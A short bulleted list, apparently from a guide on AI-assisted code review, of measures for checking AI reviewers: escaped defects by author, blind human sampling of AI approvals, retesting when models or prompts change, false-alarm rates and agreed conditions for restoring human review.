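- Escaped defects, both per thousand changes and in total, by who or what wrote and approved the change. This requires a record of which code an AI wrote.
- A random sample of AI-approved changes, read by people who do not know the verdict. Without this sample, nobody can see the misses that have not yet caused an incident.
- Detection of known defects whenever the author model, the reviewer model or its instructions change. In one of Dong's tests, a single added sentence raised the number of defective functions flagged from 10 to 25 out of 56.
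- False alarms and the response rate for correct findings, since developers may stop reading the comments.
- How well people still find defects without the AI's help, if the team depends on them for critical changes.
- The conditions for bringing back human review, such as a set number of serious escaped defects. The team should agree on these before it removes anyone from the process.
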